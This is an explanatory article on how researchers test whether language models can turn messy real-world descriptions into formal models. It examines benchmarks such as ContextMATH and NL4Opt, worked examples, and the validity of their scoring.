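# Measuring whether language models can formulate the right formal model for a messy problem

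## What formulating a problem involves, and why ordinary tests miss it

Formulating a problem means turning a described situation into a formal model, which is a set of equations, an optimisation program or a statistical target precise enough to compute with. This requires choosing which quantities matter, how they relate, what to assume and what goal to pursue. In most tests of large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, a person has already made these choices, and the test checks whether the language model calculates the answer correctly. A smaller group of tests examines formulation itself.

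A small planning problem shows how much the formulation can matter. A town has one ambulance and one road, which takes ten minutes to drive from end to end. Nine calls in ten come from one end and the rest from the other. Where should the ambulance wait?

Let x be the ambulance's distance from the busy end, in minutes. The average response time is 0.9x + 0.1(10 − x) = 1 + 0.8x. This grows with x, so a planner who wants the lowest average parks at x = 0. Callers then wait 1 minute on average, but a tenth of them wait 10. A planner who wants to shorten the worst wait minimises the larger of x and 10 − x instead, and parks in the middle of the road, at x = 5, where everybody waits 5 minutes. Both calculations are correct, so more mathematical skill wouldn't resolve the disagreement. The planners chose different quantities to minimise, and the description of the road doesn't determine which choice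 is right.

Health services face the same choice with real helicopters. Jagtenberg, Vollebergh and colleagues (2021), in *Introducing fairness in Norwegian air ambulance base location planning*, computed the best sites for eight bases in Norway, with a target of reaching patients within 45 minutes. Maximising the average chance of a timely arrival left 13 of the country's 428 municipalities with no chance of one. Maximising the product of everyone's chances, which is zero if any one person has none, gave every municipality some chance. But the choice of objective doesn't always change the result. When the same researchers asked which one or two of Norway's twelve existing bases to move, an efficiency objective and a fairness objective led to the same moves. In Iceland, Gunnarsson, Björnsdóttir and colleagues (2023), in *Locating helicopter ambulance bases in Iceland*, found that an efficiency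 model and a fairness model gave different bases in 7 of 18 scenarios, which nobody could have identified without writing down both models.

### The steps of modelling

*Guidelines for Assessment and Instruction in Mathematical Modeling Education* (Bliss, Libertini and colleagues, 2016) describes the wider process for schoolteachers. A modeller identifies a question about the world, chooses the quantities that matter, makes assumptions about them, writes the simplified question in mathematical terms, solves it, and checks whether the answer makes sense in the real world. The check often fails, and the modeller then repeats the process. The guidelines put writing the model and solving it under one heading, "do the math". For testing, the important distinction is between these two steps, because writing the model is formulation and solving it is not.

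The first step also needs splitting. Formulation begins with deciding what would make one place to keep the town's ambulance better than another, not with noticing that the town needs such a place. Checking the answer is separate from formulation, though it is how modellers discover that they formulated badly.

The guidelines describe an imaginary team of students who want to know whether cheaper petrol across town is worth the drive. Station 1 charges $3.59 a gallon and Station 2 charges $3.44, a saving of $2.25 on 15 gallons. The stations are 6 miles apart, and the 12-mile round trip in a car that does 35 miles to the gallon burns $1.18 of fuel, so the students conclude that the trip saves $1.07. They generalise this into a rule that the trip is worthwhile if (P₁ − P₂)n is greater than 2mP₂/f, where P₁ and P₂ are the two prices, n is the number of gallons, m is the distance in miles and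 f is the fuel economy. One student then draws a map and sees that Station 2 is only 4 miles off the route home, so the team has been measuring the wrong distance. Another student's mother says she would never drive 12 miles to save $1.07, because her time is worth more than that. If the detour takes twenty minutes, the rule is wrong for anyone who values their time at more than about $3.20 an hour. The students' errors were in what they chose to count, not in their arithmetic.

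Experts also miss constraints. Both Icelandic models favoured a two-base plan with one helicopter at Grímsstaðir, a farm settlement with a very harsh climate and without the infrastructure or nearby services that a base needs. Neither model contained a constraint that ruled the site out, so Gunnarsson and colleagues had to reject it afterwards for those reasons. They recommended towns with airports instead.

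Wray, Kirk and Laird (2024) note in *Eliciting Problem Specifications via Large Language Models* that a human has generally had to translate a problem into a form that an AI system can use. They quote Allen Newell, a founder of AI, who suspected in 1969 that such changes of representation "might constitute a substantial part of problem solving".

### The vocabulary of the tests

Much of the research concerns optimisation. An optimisation model has decision variables, an objective to maximise or minimise, and constraints that the variables must satisfy. *Large Language Models for Operations Research* (Xiu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the general form as minimise f(x) subject to gᵢ(x) ≤ 0 and hⱼ(x) = 0. In the ambulance problem, x is the variable, the average or the worst wait is the objective, and the constraint is that x lies between 0 and 10. A solver is software that finds the best solution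 to a model somebody has already written. Both helicopter studies used Gurobi, a commercial solver. For the ambulance problem, a solver returns 0 with the first planner's model and 5 with the second's.

Statisticians face a similar problem when they choose an estimand, the exact quantity that an analysis is meant to estimate. *What Is Your Estimand?* argues that every quantitative study should define its estimand in terms that exist outside any statistical model. *The estimands framework*, a primer for medical researchers, gives the example of an asthma trial in which some patients stopped taking the drug early or needed rescue treatment. Two possible estimands are the drug's effect on everyone assigned to it, whatever they did later, and its effect if everyone had kept to the assigned treatment. Readers had to infer from the trial's description of its methods which one the researchers wanted.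 It is also easy to overlook decision dependency, which arises when past decisions changed the outcomes recorded in the data.

The remaining terms concern scoring. A benchmark is a standard set of test problems, and its answer key is the stored set of correct answers. Each answer is based on a reference formulation, the formal model that the benchmark's designers treat as correct. *ConstraintBench* (2026) describes how the main benchmarks for optimisation modelling score answers. The language model writes code for a solver, and the testers run the code and compare the resulting objective value with the stored one. This method, optimal-value matching, needs a single number to compare, which a twenty-page report for a modelling contest does not supply. For such work, testers often use an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's output against written criteria. The judge may itself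 be unreliable, so Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We?*, compared automatic scores with those of human experts.

Contamination is the presence of test problems, their solutions or close variants in a language model's training data. It matters for any test, but formulation tests are especially exposed because they borrow heavily from textbooks. *OPT-Engine* (2026) concludes that language models often rely on standard textbook formulations, many of which are probably in their training data. A model can reproduce one of these without working it out from the problem.

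### Three senses of "right"

People who call a formulation right may mean that it is equivalent to a reference, even if the two use different symbols. *LLMs for Mathematical Modeling* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the Mamo benchmark, gives the example of a car that starts from rest and accelerates at 1 metre per second squared for 5 seconds. One modeller writes an equation for position, y″ = 1, and solves it for y(5). Another writes an equation for speed, v′ = 1, and adds up the speed over the 5 seconds. Both describe the same motion and get 12.5 metres. Mamo's scoring compares the answers because comparing the equations by hand is slow.

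Matching answers are good evidence of equivalence but not proof. Suppose the answer key for the ambulance problem is 5 minutes, taken from the planner who minimised the worst wait. A language model mistakenly treats both ends of the road as equally busy and minimises the average wait. That average is 0.5x + 0.5(10 − x), which equals 5 wherever the ambulance stands. The test marks this formulation correct, although it contradicts the stated uneven split of calls and rates every spot on the road equally. *SAILOR* (2026), which presents a system for recovering missing details from users, notes that in its own scoring, a matching objective value does not guarantee that the system has recovered the intended solution.

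Consistency with the stated facts is a different standard. A consistent formulation uses the given numbers and contradicts nothing in the description. Both ambulance planners' models meet this standard, although a test with only one of them in its key would fail the other. But when a description gives few details, a great many formulations fit it, so the standard is easy to meet.

The user normally cares about whether the formulation is fit for its purpose. Parker (2020), in the philosophy of science paper *Model Evaluation*, develops the view that a model is good or bad only relative to a purpose. Whether it is adequate depends jointly on the thing it represents, the person using it, how they use it, the circumstances and the goal. A consistent model may therefore be unfit because it answers the wrong question, and a useful one may be inconsistent because it leaves out something its maker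 knows to be true, such as a causal process whose contribution the modeller wants to isolate. Parker adds that people often state purposes ambiguously, so an evaluator has to settle what the purpose is before judging the model. Of the three standards, fitness for purpose matters most in practice and is by far the hardest to put in an answer key.

### Three degrees of difficulty

Formulation problems also differ in how much they leave the person or machine to decide. The ambulance problem can be posed with few or many of those decisions already made.

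The easiest case is *translation*, where the description contains everything the formal model needs and only has to be restated in formal language. "Place the ambulance so that the average wait is as short as possible" states the goal, and the percentages give the weights. A careful reader can write the model by going through the description phrase by phrase.

At the next degree, *inference*, the goal is still explicit but some conditions are only implied. Suppose the town wants the shortest average wait and will lose its ambulance licence if anyone ever waits more than seven minutes. This implies a limit on where the ambulance may stand. The far end must be within seven minutes, so x has to be at least 3, and the best average rises from 1 minute to 3.4. Someone who translated only the explicit goal would put the ambulance in the wrong place. *SolverLLM* (2025) uses a finer, five-level scale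 for optimisation problems, and also separates direct limits on resources from implicit logic and conditional dependencies.

*Choice* is the hardest degree, as in "Where should we keep the ambulance?" The goal or the assumptions are missing, so the modeller must choose and defend them, or ask the user. Bliss and colleagues show that a little rewording can turn a routine sum into such a problem. "Jim has six pretzels and Suzy has three" requires only addition. "How many pretzels should we pack for the family picnic?" also uses addition, but the child must first decide who is coming and how much they eat. Students may build completely different valid models of such a problem and get different answers. Asking the user is of limited help, because the users described in *SAILOR* do not know which numbers a formulation requires.

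This scale measures how hard a problem is to formulate, which has little to do with how hard it is to solve. *Complex Cognition* (2026) similarly distinguishes well-structured problems, which have sufficient conditions and clear goals, from ill-structured ones, and notes that well-structured problems can also be very difficult. A famous conjecture may remain unproved for a century yet need no formulation, because it is already stated formally. The ambulance question takes two lines of algebra once somebody has decided what the town wants.

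That gap has become pressing because language models now solve many well-posed problems, including famous open ones in mathematics. Since somebody had already posed each of those problems, high scores on them no longer show much about how models perform when nobody has, as is usually the case in a hospital, a firm or a new field of research. *EngiBench* (2025), a benchmark of engineering problems, argues that most earlier benchmarks test calculation and formal reasoning under clean, well-defined conditions.

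The conditions are clean because an answer key needs one answer per question. Huang and colleagues required every Mamo question to have a single numerical answer, to specify its precision, and to be solvable directly once the model is written. They also required a real-world setting that does not reveal the model, so the questions do test formulation. But a question with only one acceptable number leaves the solver little room to choose a goal.

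Repairing a benchmark can also remove the choices that formulation requires. *OptiMind* (2025) reports many flawed items in existing optimisation benchmarks, including a facility-location problem that asked for minimum cost and maximum coverage at once. Its researchers corrected such items by hand. This was sensible for a test of translation, since an answer key cannot score two conflicting goals with one number, but it removed the conflict that a real planner would have had to settle. This affects construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. A high score on the repaired items is good evidence that a language model can translate a goal into mathematics, but very weak evidence that it can choose the goal.

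## Separating formulation from solving by hiding known problems in stories

When a language model gets a word problem wrong, the answer alone doesn't show whether it misunderstood the situation or miscalculated. One way to find out is to take a problem the model can already solve and change the description but not the mathematics. If the model then fails, it probably had trouble translating the story into mathematics.

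Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Abstract to Contextual*, built a benchmark on this principle called ContextMATH (CORE-MATH in the conference abstract). They started with the 60 problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, a hard American school contest in which every answer is a whole number. They then added 262 problems from MATH-500, an easier collection, after dropping its simplest ones.

They rewrote these problems as stories in two ways. Scenario Grounding replaces the symbols with real-world objects but keeps every number and relation explicit. Complexity Scaling hides conditions in the story, and the reader has to work them out. For example, a story might give the number of different pairs that a set of indicator lights can form (300) instead of the number of lights (25). Only the AIME problems have a Complexity Scaling version.

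One AIME 2025 problem is to count the ordered triples of positive whole numbers, none larger than 3⁶, whose cubes add up to a multiple of 3⁷, and give the remainder when that count is divided by 1,000. The plain story turns this into the same problem about three components of an energy system. Their settings can't exceed 729 (3⁶), and the cubes of the settings must add up to a multiple of 2,187 (3⁷).

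In the version with hidden conditions, three drones each fly a whole number of steps below some power of 3. A flight of 250 steps is short enough and one of 2,000 is too long, so the limit must be 729. The cubes of the three step counts must add up to a multiple of another power of 3. A total of 1,458, which is 2 × 3⁶, fails and 8,748, which is 4 × 3⁷, works, so that power must be 3⁷.

The drone story mistakenly requires the drones to stay below the threshold of 729, whereas the original problem allows 729 itself. Leaving out 729 cuts the number of triples from 885,735 to 873,422, which changes the answer from 735 to 422. A model that took the story literally would be marked wrong.

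This slip got past a fairly careful process. A language model, o1-mini, drafted, checked and revised each story. Three experts with backgrounds in competition mathematics then reviewed the story and independently wrote out the mathematical problem behind it to see whether it matched the original. They also tried the stories on Gemini and GPT-5 and looked for ambiguities whenever those models failed.

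### How much the stories lowered scores

Cao and colleagues tested 46 open models, whose weights anyone can download, and 15 proprietary ones. Both groups lost an average of 13 percentage points on the plain stories. On the stories with hidden conditions, the open models lost an average of 34 points and the proprietary models lost 20.

The figure of 34 is misleading because the open models' starting average includes the easier MATH-500 problems, which have no version with hidden conditions. The proprietary models were tested only on the AIME problems. On AIME alone, the open models lost about 22 points, so the apparent difference between open and proprietary models almost disappears.

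The scores of three of the stronger models, in per cent, were:

| Model | Contest | Original | Plain story | Hidden conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | AIME 2024 | 90.0 | 83.3 | 80.0 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | AIME 2025 | 90.0 | 80.0 | 66.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | AIME 2024 | 93.3 | 70.0 | 66.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | AIME 2025 | 86.7 | 73.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen3-32B (Alibaba) | AIME 2024 | 81.2 | 67.9 | 57.1 |
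| Qwen3-32B (Alibaba) | AIME 2025 | 70.0 | 54.4 | 45.0 |

Each contest year has only 30 problems, and the proprietary models attempted each one once. GPT-5's drop from 90% to 80% on AIME 2025 is therefore a difference of three problems, which would be weak evidence on its own, but nearly all of the 61 models did worse on the stories. The researchers also wrote two more sets of plain stories for AIME 2024. GPT-5 averaged 82.2% over all three sets, so its score on that contest didn't depend much on one set of stories.

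The plain stories test formulation more cleanly. Stories with hidden conditions require small extra calculations, and the instructions for writing them also called for plausible but irrelevant details. The larger drop on those stories therefore reflects extra solving as well as formulation.

### What went wrong in the failures

To find the cause of the drop, Cao and colleagues collected story versions of AIME problems that DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro or Qwen3-32B had failed after solving the original. GPT-5 then sorted the errors into formulation, calculation, logic and other. For each of the three models, about 80% of the failures involved a formulation error. In one story, a gear must not exceed six rotations per minute, and R1 did not infer that each rotation takes at least ten seconds.

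Formulation was bound to account for a large share of these failures, because the researchers kept only problems that the model had already solved in their original form, which removed most cases where the mathematics was too hard. The 80% figure helps explain why stories are harder than bare problems, but it does not show why language models get mathematics wrong in general. It also depends on GPT-5's judgement, and Cao and colleagues report no human check of its classifications.

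Their main example of a formulation error gives some reason for doubt, because the story's wording is at least partly responsible for the error. One rectangular platform is 107 metres long and 16 wide, and another is 184 long and 17 wide. Each has two corners on a straight track. R1 laid the 107-metre side of the first platform and the 17-metre side of the second along the track, and calculated a distance of about 60.5 metres instead of 104. GPT-5 classified this as a misreading. But the story puts the back-right and front-right corners of the first platform on the track, and the front-left and front-right corners of the second. If "long" means front to back on both platforms, R1's layout is correct. The expected answer requires "long" to mean front to back on one platform and side to side on the other.

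Two flawed examples don't establish how common such flaws are. Sayeedi, Sayeedi and colleagues provide a rough comparison in *Did the Problem Actually Get Harder?* (2026). They used language models to reword programming problems, and people who checked 480 of the results found that 20 (4.2%) were not faithful to the original. At that rate, a set of 30 stories would contain about one bad problem. That isn't enough to explain the drops in ContextMATH, but it matters when a model solves only three fewer problems.

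### Is a correct formulation a prerequisite?

Cao and colleagues also measured formulation directly. In a separate prompt, they asked a model to reduce each story to its mathematical core without solving it, and o1-mini judged whether the result was equivalent to the original problem. Let F mean that the judge accepted the formulation, and R that the model reached the right answer when it solved the story in another run. The researchers report three measures:

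- *Formulation accuracy*, P(F), is the share of stories that the model formulated correctly.
- *Necessity*, P(F | R), is the share of correctly answered stories that the model also formulated correctly.
- *Sufficiency*, P(R | F), is the share of correctly formulated stories that the model also answered correctly.

GPT-5's formulation accuracy was 90.5% on the MATH-500 stories, 85.0% on AIME 2024 and 73.3% on AIME 2025. Problems that are harder to solve were apparently also harder to formulate.

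Cao and colleagues conclude that a correct formulation is a prerequisite for a correct answer. GPT-5's results on AIME 2025 don't support so strong a word. Its necessity and sufficiency were both 79.2%, which makes it possible to work out how often it answered correctly after a formulation that the judge had rejected:

P(F and R) = P(F) × P(R | F) = 0.733 × 0.792 ≈ 0.581

P(R) = P(F and R) / P(F | R) = 0.581 / 0.792 ≈ 0.733

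P(R | not F) = (0.733 − 0.581) / (1 − 0.733) ≈ 0.57

So GPT-5 got the right answer more than half the time when its formulation was supposedly wrong. The separate percentages for the 30 plain stories and the 30 with hidden conditions make it possible to recover the actual counts:

| GPT-5 on AIME 2025 stories | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Judge accepted the formulation | 35 | 9 |
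| Judge rejected the formulation | 9 | 7 |

Adding the same calculation for AIME 2024 gives totals of 15 right answers out of 25 rejected formulations (60%) and 78 out of 95 accepted ones (82%). GPT-5 was right more often when its formulation was accepted, but it still often reached the right answer when its formulation was rejected.

A necessity of 79.2% is also only weak evidence that formulating and answering are linked. If they were unrelated, necessity would equal formulation accuracy, which was already 73.3%. The link looks stronger for some smaller models. Qwen3-4B, for example, averaged 61.6% for formulation accuracy and 79.2% for necessity over all the stories.

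GPT-5 presumably didn't solve nine contest problems by luck. The separate prompts are one likely explanation, since a model may restate a story badly in one run and read it correctly in another. The judge also makes mistakes. It agreed with humans in over 90% of cases when the researchers checked it on two Qwen models, but an error rate close to 10% could still mean five or six wrong verdicts among 60 stories. A formulation also counts as wrong if it faithfully follows a flawed story, as a literal reading of the drone problem would. And GPT-5 may have recognised some of the contest problems from its training data. With only 16 rejected formulations, we can't tell how much each of these contributed.

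In logic, F is necessary for R only if R never happens without F. Cao and colleagues use "necessity" to mean a measure of association between two separate performances. A model that answers correctly without luck or memory must have formulated the problem properly at some point, but perhaps not in the text the judge read.

Giving a model the original problem amounts to giving it a correct formulation, so comparing scores on the originals and the stories measures how formulation affects the answer. GPT-5 scored 90% on the original AIME 2025 problems and averaged 73.3% on the two kinds of story. This is better evidence that formulation matters than the conditional probabilities, which can't measure the effect of changing the formulation.

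It also weakens Cao and colleagues' conclusion that imperfect sufficiency is evidence of a second bottleneck, in reasoning after the formulation is right. GPT-5 failed 9 of the 44 stories it had formulated correctly (20%) but only 3 of the 30 original AIME 2025 problems (10%), so some of the nine failures were probably misreadings in the solving run.

### Leaving the solving to software

A more direct way to isolate formulation is to take the solving away from the language model. Duchnowski, Pavlick and Koller (2025), in *A Knapsack by Any Other Name*, did this with three textbook optimisation problems. In one of them, graph colouring, the task is to colour the points of a network with as few colours as possible so that no two linked points share a colour. One everyday version presents the same network as friendships among students, whom a teacher has to divide into as few groups as possible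 without putting friends together.

In one of their tests, the language model only had to write the problem as code for Gurobi, a solver. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, reached the best solution for 56.0% of the textbook colouring problems but only 12.2% of the everyday ones. On the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities, its score fell from 86.0% to 48.9%. It fell only from 89.3% to 81.8% when the task was to choose the most valuable items within a weight limit. Gurobi searched for the solution in both versions, so the extra failures can't be due to the model being bad at searching.

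DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before it answers, was much less sensitive to the everyday wording. It scored 91.3% on textbook colouring and 97.1% on the everyday versions, though everyday wording lowered its travelling salesman score by 5.6 points. But its score on textbook colouring fell to 51.3% when the rule was reversed so that no two *unlinked* points could share a colour. Duchnowski and colleagues had also swapped the linked and unlinked pairs in the network, so the same colouring remained correct and the problem was no harder to solve.

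R1 identified the textbook problem by name in about 70% of cases. This helps when the story is a famous problem in disguise, but it is less useful when the problem only resembles a famous one, which is probably more common outside a test.

Even this design measures formulation imperfectly, because a run can fail when its optimisation model is good. The researchers read 100 of R1's failures in the solver test and found that 41% involved extra output after the answer, which often broke the required format. Another 32% came from Python errors, and 20% involved mistakes in copying the problem's details, such as forgotten links in a network.

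### Training models to formulate

If formulation is a distinct skill, it should be possible to train it. Cao and colleagues took three base versions of Qwen3 and trained each on 50,000 ordinary mathematics problems, on stories made from those problems, or on both, using the same number of training steps each time. After training on ordinary problems, the 14-billion-parameter model solved 39.0% of the plain AIME 2024 stories. Training on stories raised this to 46.4%, and training on both raised it to 52.5%.

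Not all of this improvement was in formulation, since training on stories also raised the same model's score on the original AIME 2024 problems, from 50.4% to 58.3%. Averaged over the two AIME years and MATH-500, the gap between original problems and plain stories was 13.5 points after training on ordinary problems and 13.2 after training on stories. Only the mixture narrowed it substantially, to 8.5 points. For the two smaller models, the mixture narrowed the gap by about 2 and 3 points.

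In a second experiment, the researchers divided the work between two models. One restated the story as a mathematical problem, and the other solved the restatement. Qwen3-8B averaged 53.9% when it solved the stories directly and 53.4% when an untrained Qwen3-14B restated them first. The researchers then trained the restating model on pairs of stories and original problems. Surprisingly, the average fell to 20.8% with a trained 8B model and 22.3% with a trained 14B one.

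Cao and colleagues saw no sign of overfitting and concluded that formulation is hard to learn from pairs of stories and finished formulations alone. The pairs leave out the reasoning that connects the two, so training may have taught the models to write a formulation immediately instead of working through the story. The experiment didn't test this explanation. Although this way of training a specialist failed badly, the result doesn't rule out specialists trained in other ways.

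### Newer models and tidier problems

The newest model with a ContextMATH score is GPT-5, from August 2025. Sayeedi and colleagues tested twelve models in October 2026, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. They asked each model to write programs that solved stated problems. Half of the problem types have a known fast method, and the rest are close variants with no known fast method, such as colouring a network with three colours instead of two.

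When the researchers removed the familiar textbook wording, average accuracy fell from 86.0% to 56.4% on the problems with a fast method, and from 61.4% to 41.9% on harder related problems. Wording still mattered, but the test was partly designed to produce large drops, because an automatic system had kept rewriting the problems until a panel of four other models failed. Many failures also had little to do with formulation. On the harder problems, crashes were the largest category of failure, and nearly half of all crashes came from malformed or truncated code.

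The averages also combine models of very different ability. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 94.4% of the reworded problems that have a fast method, while the small Gemma-3-4B solved 16.4%. The strongest models of late 2026 might therefore lose much less on ContextMATH than GPT-5 did, but Sayeedi and colleagues' results don't show whether they would.

A more basic objection is that rewriting a contest problem as a story doesn't make it a real modelling problem. Each ContextMATH story is supposed to contain everything needed for the answer, and asks for a single number. The plain stories require translation and those with hidden conditions require some inference, but neither kind requires the solver to choose a goal. Knowledge of the world would help in real modelling, but it doesn't help much here, because there is no practical reason for operations such as cubing the settings of an energy system. Duchnowski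 and colleagues use more natural stories, but they acknowledge that real problems such as airline scheduling often don't match a single textbook problem. They add that a real tourist usually couldn't assign a satisfaction score to every museum in Paris.

Both groups defend their designs for the control they give. Cao and colleagues argue that real cases are expensive to collect, while established benchmarks come with reliable answers. Duchnowski and colleagues wanted to isolate the effect of wording, not to predict how models perform in real life. This defence is good because a messy real problem usually has no bare version to compare it with, and without one it is hard to tell a bad formulation from a bad calculation. But the control makes failure on these tests more informative than success. A model that can't translate a complete, unambiguous story will probably struggle when it also has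 to decide what the problem is, but it may still struggle with that decision even if it translates the story correctly.

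## Testing with operations-research word problems

Operations research is the branch of applied mathematics that helps organisations use limited staff, machines and money. Its textbooks contain many short business stories for students to turn into optimisation models, and researchers have built the largest family of formulation tests from such stories. These stories are closer to what a firm might want to know than a contest problem about drones is.

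Suppose a workshop makes desks and bookcases. A desk earns $100 and takes 5 hours of work, and a bookcase earns $60 and takes 4. The carpenters have 60 hours a week between them. Everything they finish leaves on Friday in a van with room for 20 bookcases, and a desk takes up as much room as two bookcases. How many of each should the workshop make to earn the most?

If x is the number of desks and y the number of bookcases, the optimisation model is:

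maximise 100x + 60y

subject to 5x + 4y ≤ 60 (hours of work)

2x + y ≤ 20 (room in the van)

x ≥ 0, y ≥ 0, both whole numbers

The hours are obviously a limit, but the van sounds like background. Nothing in the story rules out two-thirds of a desk or a negative number of bookcases, so the modeller has to supply those conditions. Adding them one at a time changes the answer:

| Conditions in the model | Best plan | Weekly profit |
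|---|---|---|
| Hours only | None | Grows without limit |
| Hours, no negative quantities | 12 desks, 0 bookcases | $1,200 |
| The same, plus the van | 6⅔ desks, 6⅔ bookcases | $1,066.67 |
| The same, plus whole units | 7 desks, 6 bookcases | $1,060 |

The model in the first row allows negative numbers of bookcases. Every five bookcases subtracted "frees" 20 hours, enough for four more desks, and the swap raises the profit by $100. Rounding the answer in the third row doesn't fix it, because seven of each would take 63 hours and six of each would earn only $960.

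An implicit condition can also change the objective. Li, Xu and colleagues give an example in *COOPA* (2026), in which a manager assigns five workers to the five stations of an assembly line and wants the highest overall capacity. The line moves only as fast as its slowest station, and the best possible rate is 5 pieces a minute. OpenAI's o4-mini first maximised the sum of the five stations' speeds instead. In this problem both objectives give the same assignment, but the sum is 28, so the manager would expect more than five times what the line could produce.

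### What each dataset added

The first dataset, NL4Opt, came from a 2022 competition. *NL4Opt Competition* (Ramamonjison, Yu and colleagues, 2023) describes 1,101 annotated linear problems, with 289 kept for testing. In a linear problem, the formal model only multiplies variables by fixed numbers and adds the results. The training problems were about sales, advertising and investment, while three-quarters of the test problems were about production, transport and science, to test whether a system could handle unfamiliar subjects.

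Entrants first labelled the parts of each text, such as the variables and the limits, and then wrote the model. The organisers gave them the correct labels for the second task, so much of the work of interpreting the text was already done.

Later datasets made the stories longer or the models harder:

- **ComplexOR** has 37 problems from papers, textbooks and industry. According to Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *ORThought*, its creators wanted the implicit constraints and specialist terms of real descriptions.
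- **NLP4LP** has 269 problems with longer descriptions, some of which need whole-number variables. Like ComplexOR, it keeps the numbers apart from the text, so that the same model can be reused with new data.
- **Mamo** has 652 easy optimisation problems at high-school level and 211 complex ones at undergraduate level. It also added 346 problems about differential equations.
- **IndustryOR** has 100 industrial cases of many mathematical types, some with tables of data.
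- **OptiBench** has 605 problems, including nonlinear ones. A separate dataset of 816 problems has the same name.
- **OptMATH** has hard scheduling and location problems, such as choosing the order in which aircraft land. Its creators also generated about 200,000 training examples, according to *Opti-Agent-Bench* (2026).

Most of these problems are small. *A Survey of Optimization Modeling Meets LLMs* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, 2025) measured complexity by counting variables and constraints. The average was 5.6 for NL4Opt, 6.0 for ComplexOR and 14.1 for IndustryOR, which had the highest average.

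### Scores then and now

Xiao and colleagues also tested GPT-4o on the datasets after removing faulty problems. Its scores are now mainly of historical interest. The table compares them with high scores reported in *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2026), a survey; *OptiAgent* (2026), which presents a system of cooperating language models; and *JOR-Bench* (Jinnai, 2026).

| Dataset | GPT-4o, % | High score reported in 2026, % | System |
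|---|---|---|---|
| NL4Opt | 61.2 | 97.3 | LLMOPT |
| Mamo, easy | 70.3 | 96 | LLMOPT |
| ComplexOR | 42.9 | 100 | *OptiAgent* |
| NLP4LP | 73.6 | 89 | SIRL |
| Mamo, complex | 57.7 | 85.8 | LLMOPT |
| IndustryOR | 38.1 | 81.0 | GPT-OSS-120B |
| OptiBench | 48.4 | 77.9 | CAT-Thinking |
| OptMATH | – | 73.2 | GPT-OSS-120B |

Researchers trained the models LLMOPT and SIRL specifically for optimisation. GPT-OSS-120B is a general-purpose open model from OpenAI, and CAT-Thinking is a small Japanese one.

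The rows are only roughly comparable because researchers use different versions of the datasets. The best IndustryOR score in the survey is 57%, far below the 81% that Jinnai measured. Xiao and colleagues found errors in at least 54% of the original IndustryOR problems, so Jinnai may well have used a corrected version.

Models already score nearly as high as they can on NL4Opt and the easy part of Mamo. Li and colleagues excluded both from their tests as saturated, along with NLP4LP. ComplexOR also leaves little room for improvement, since GPT-5.4 reached 83.3% on it without the OptiAgent system. GPT-5.4 scored 80.5% on NLP4LP, but at least a fifth of the original problems have errors, so scores may not be able to rise much further.

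Models' scores still differ on harder collections of problems. GPT-5.2 averaged 70.6% on three of these collections when run within Li and colleagues' system. None of these results include the strongest models of late 2026, which would probably do better.

### Failures that have little to do with formulation

A model can fail these problems because of faulty code, as in Duchnowski and colleagues' solver test. In *Harnessing Language Models as Optimization Modeling Agents*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen models on nine datasets. Qwen3-14B averaged 17.5% when it had to write a solver program in one attempt, and 67.0% when it could run its program, look at the output and revise. It was never told whether its answer was correct, so much of the improvement probably came from repairing code that didn't run.

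Once the code works, formulation is the larger problem. Li and colleagues report that missing or wrong variables, constraints and objectives account for 50 to 70% of failures across several studies. Running the code doesn't reveal that it models the wrong problem.

In Jinnai's results, GPT-OSS-120B also failed problems that it had solved correctly. It scored 73.2% on the difficult OptMATH problems but only 17.6% on NL4Opt. In one NL4Opt problem, rescuers have to carry at least 300 ducks to shore by boat and canoe in the shortest total time. The model correctly answered that they need 12 boat trips and 23 canoe trips, but the answer key lists the total time, 1,160 minutes. This kind of mismatch accounted for 78% of the model's failures on NL4Opt.

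The model did not follow the prompt's instruction to give the objective value. But NL4Opt problems often end with a question about how many of each thing to use, as the workshop problem does, and the workshop's owner would want the answer "7 desks and 6 bookcases".

Jinnai mainly wanted to find out whether the language of a problem matters. A language model translated 1,319 problems from five of the datasets into Japanese, and Jinnai corrected the translations. Seven open models were on average 0.3 percentage points less accurate in Japanese than in English. When each model's scores in the two languages were compared on each dataset, 28 of the 35 comparisons showed no significant difference. The ability to formulate these problems is therefore not tied to English, at least for textbook-style stories.

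The averages hide some large differences on individual problems. Swallow-32B, a model with extra training in Japanese, had similar totals on OptMATH in Japanese and English, but it often solved different problems in each. It solved 19% of the problems in both languages, another 30% only in Japanese and 23% only in English. Ordinary variation between runs may explain part of this.

### Formulation or translation?

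The main objection to these datasets is that many descriptions match the formal model almost line by line. One problem in *JOR-Bench* concerns an accounting firm. Full-time employees work 8 hours a shift for $300, and part-time employees work 4 hours for $100. The firm needs 500 hours of labour, has $15,000 to spend and wants as few workers as possible. If f and p are the numbers of full-time and part-time workers, each requirement becomes one line:

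- 500 hours of labour: 8f + 4p ≥ 500
- A budget of $15,000: 300f + 100p ≤ 15,000
- As few workers as possible: minimise f + p

Someone could write this formulation without knowing anything about accounting firms. It is translation, in the sense introduced earlier, though a little inference is needed to see that the number of workers must be a whole number.

The way researchers produce problems encourages this close match, because a story written to fit a finished model will naturally contain a phrase for each part of that model. Huang and colleagues built part of the Mamo benchmark by generating the mathematics first, with random numbers, and then having GPT-4 write a story around it. OptiBench also starts with models and derives the descriptions from them.

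*Synthesizing mixed-integer linear programming models from natural language descriptions* (2023) discusses four levels of abstraction in problem descriptions, from those that state every part of the model to those that resemble what someone unfamiliar with optimisation would write.

Some descriptions do require more, such as Xiao and colleagues' example about deciding which power plants to run each hour. The running plants must be able to increase their output by a certain reserve in case demand is higher than expected. The survey's solution wrongly adds up the difference between maximum and current output for all plants, including those that are switched off. Suppose two plants can each produce 100 megawatts, and one runs at 90 while the other is off. The formula counts 110 megawatts of reserve, although the running plant can add only 10. A correct model would count a plant's maximum output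 only when the plant is on.

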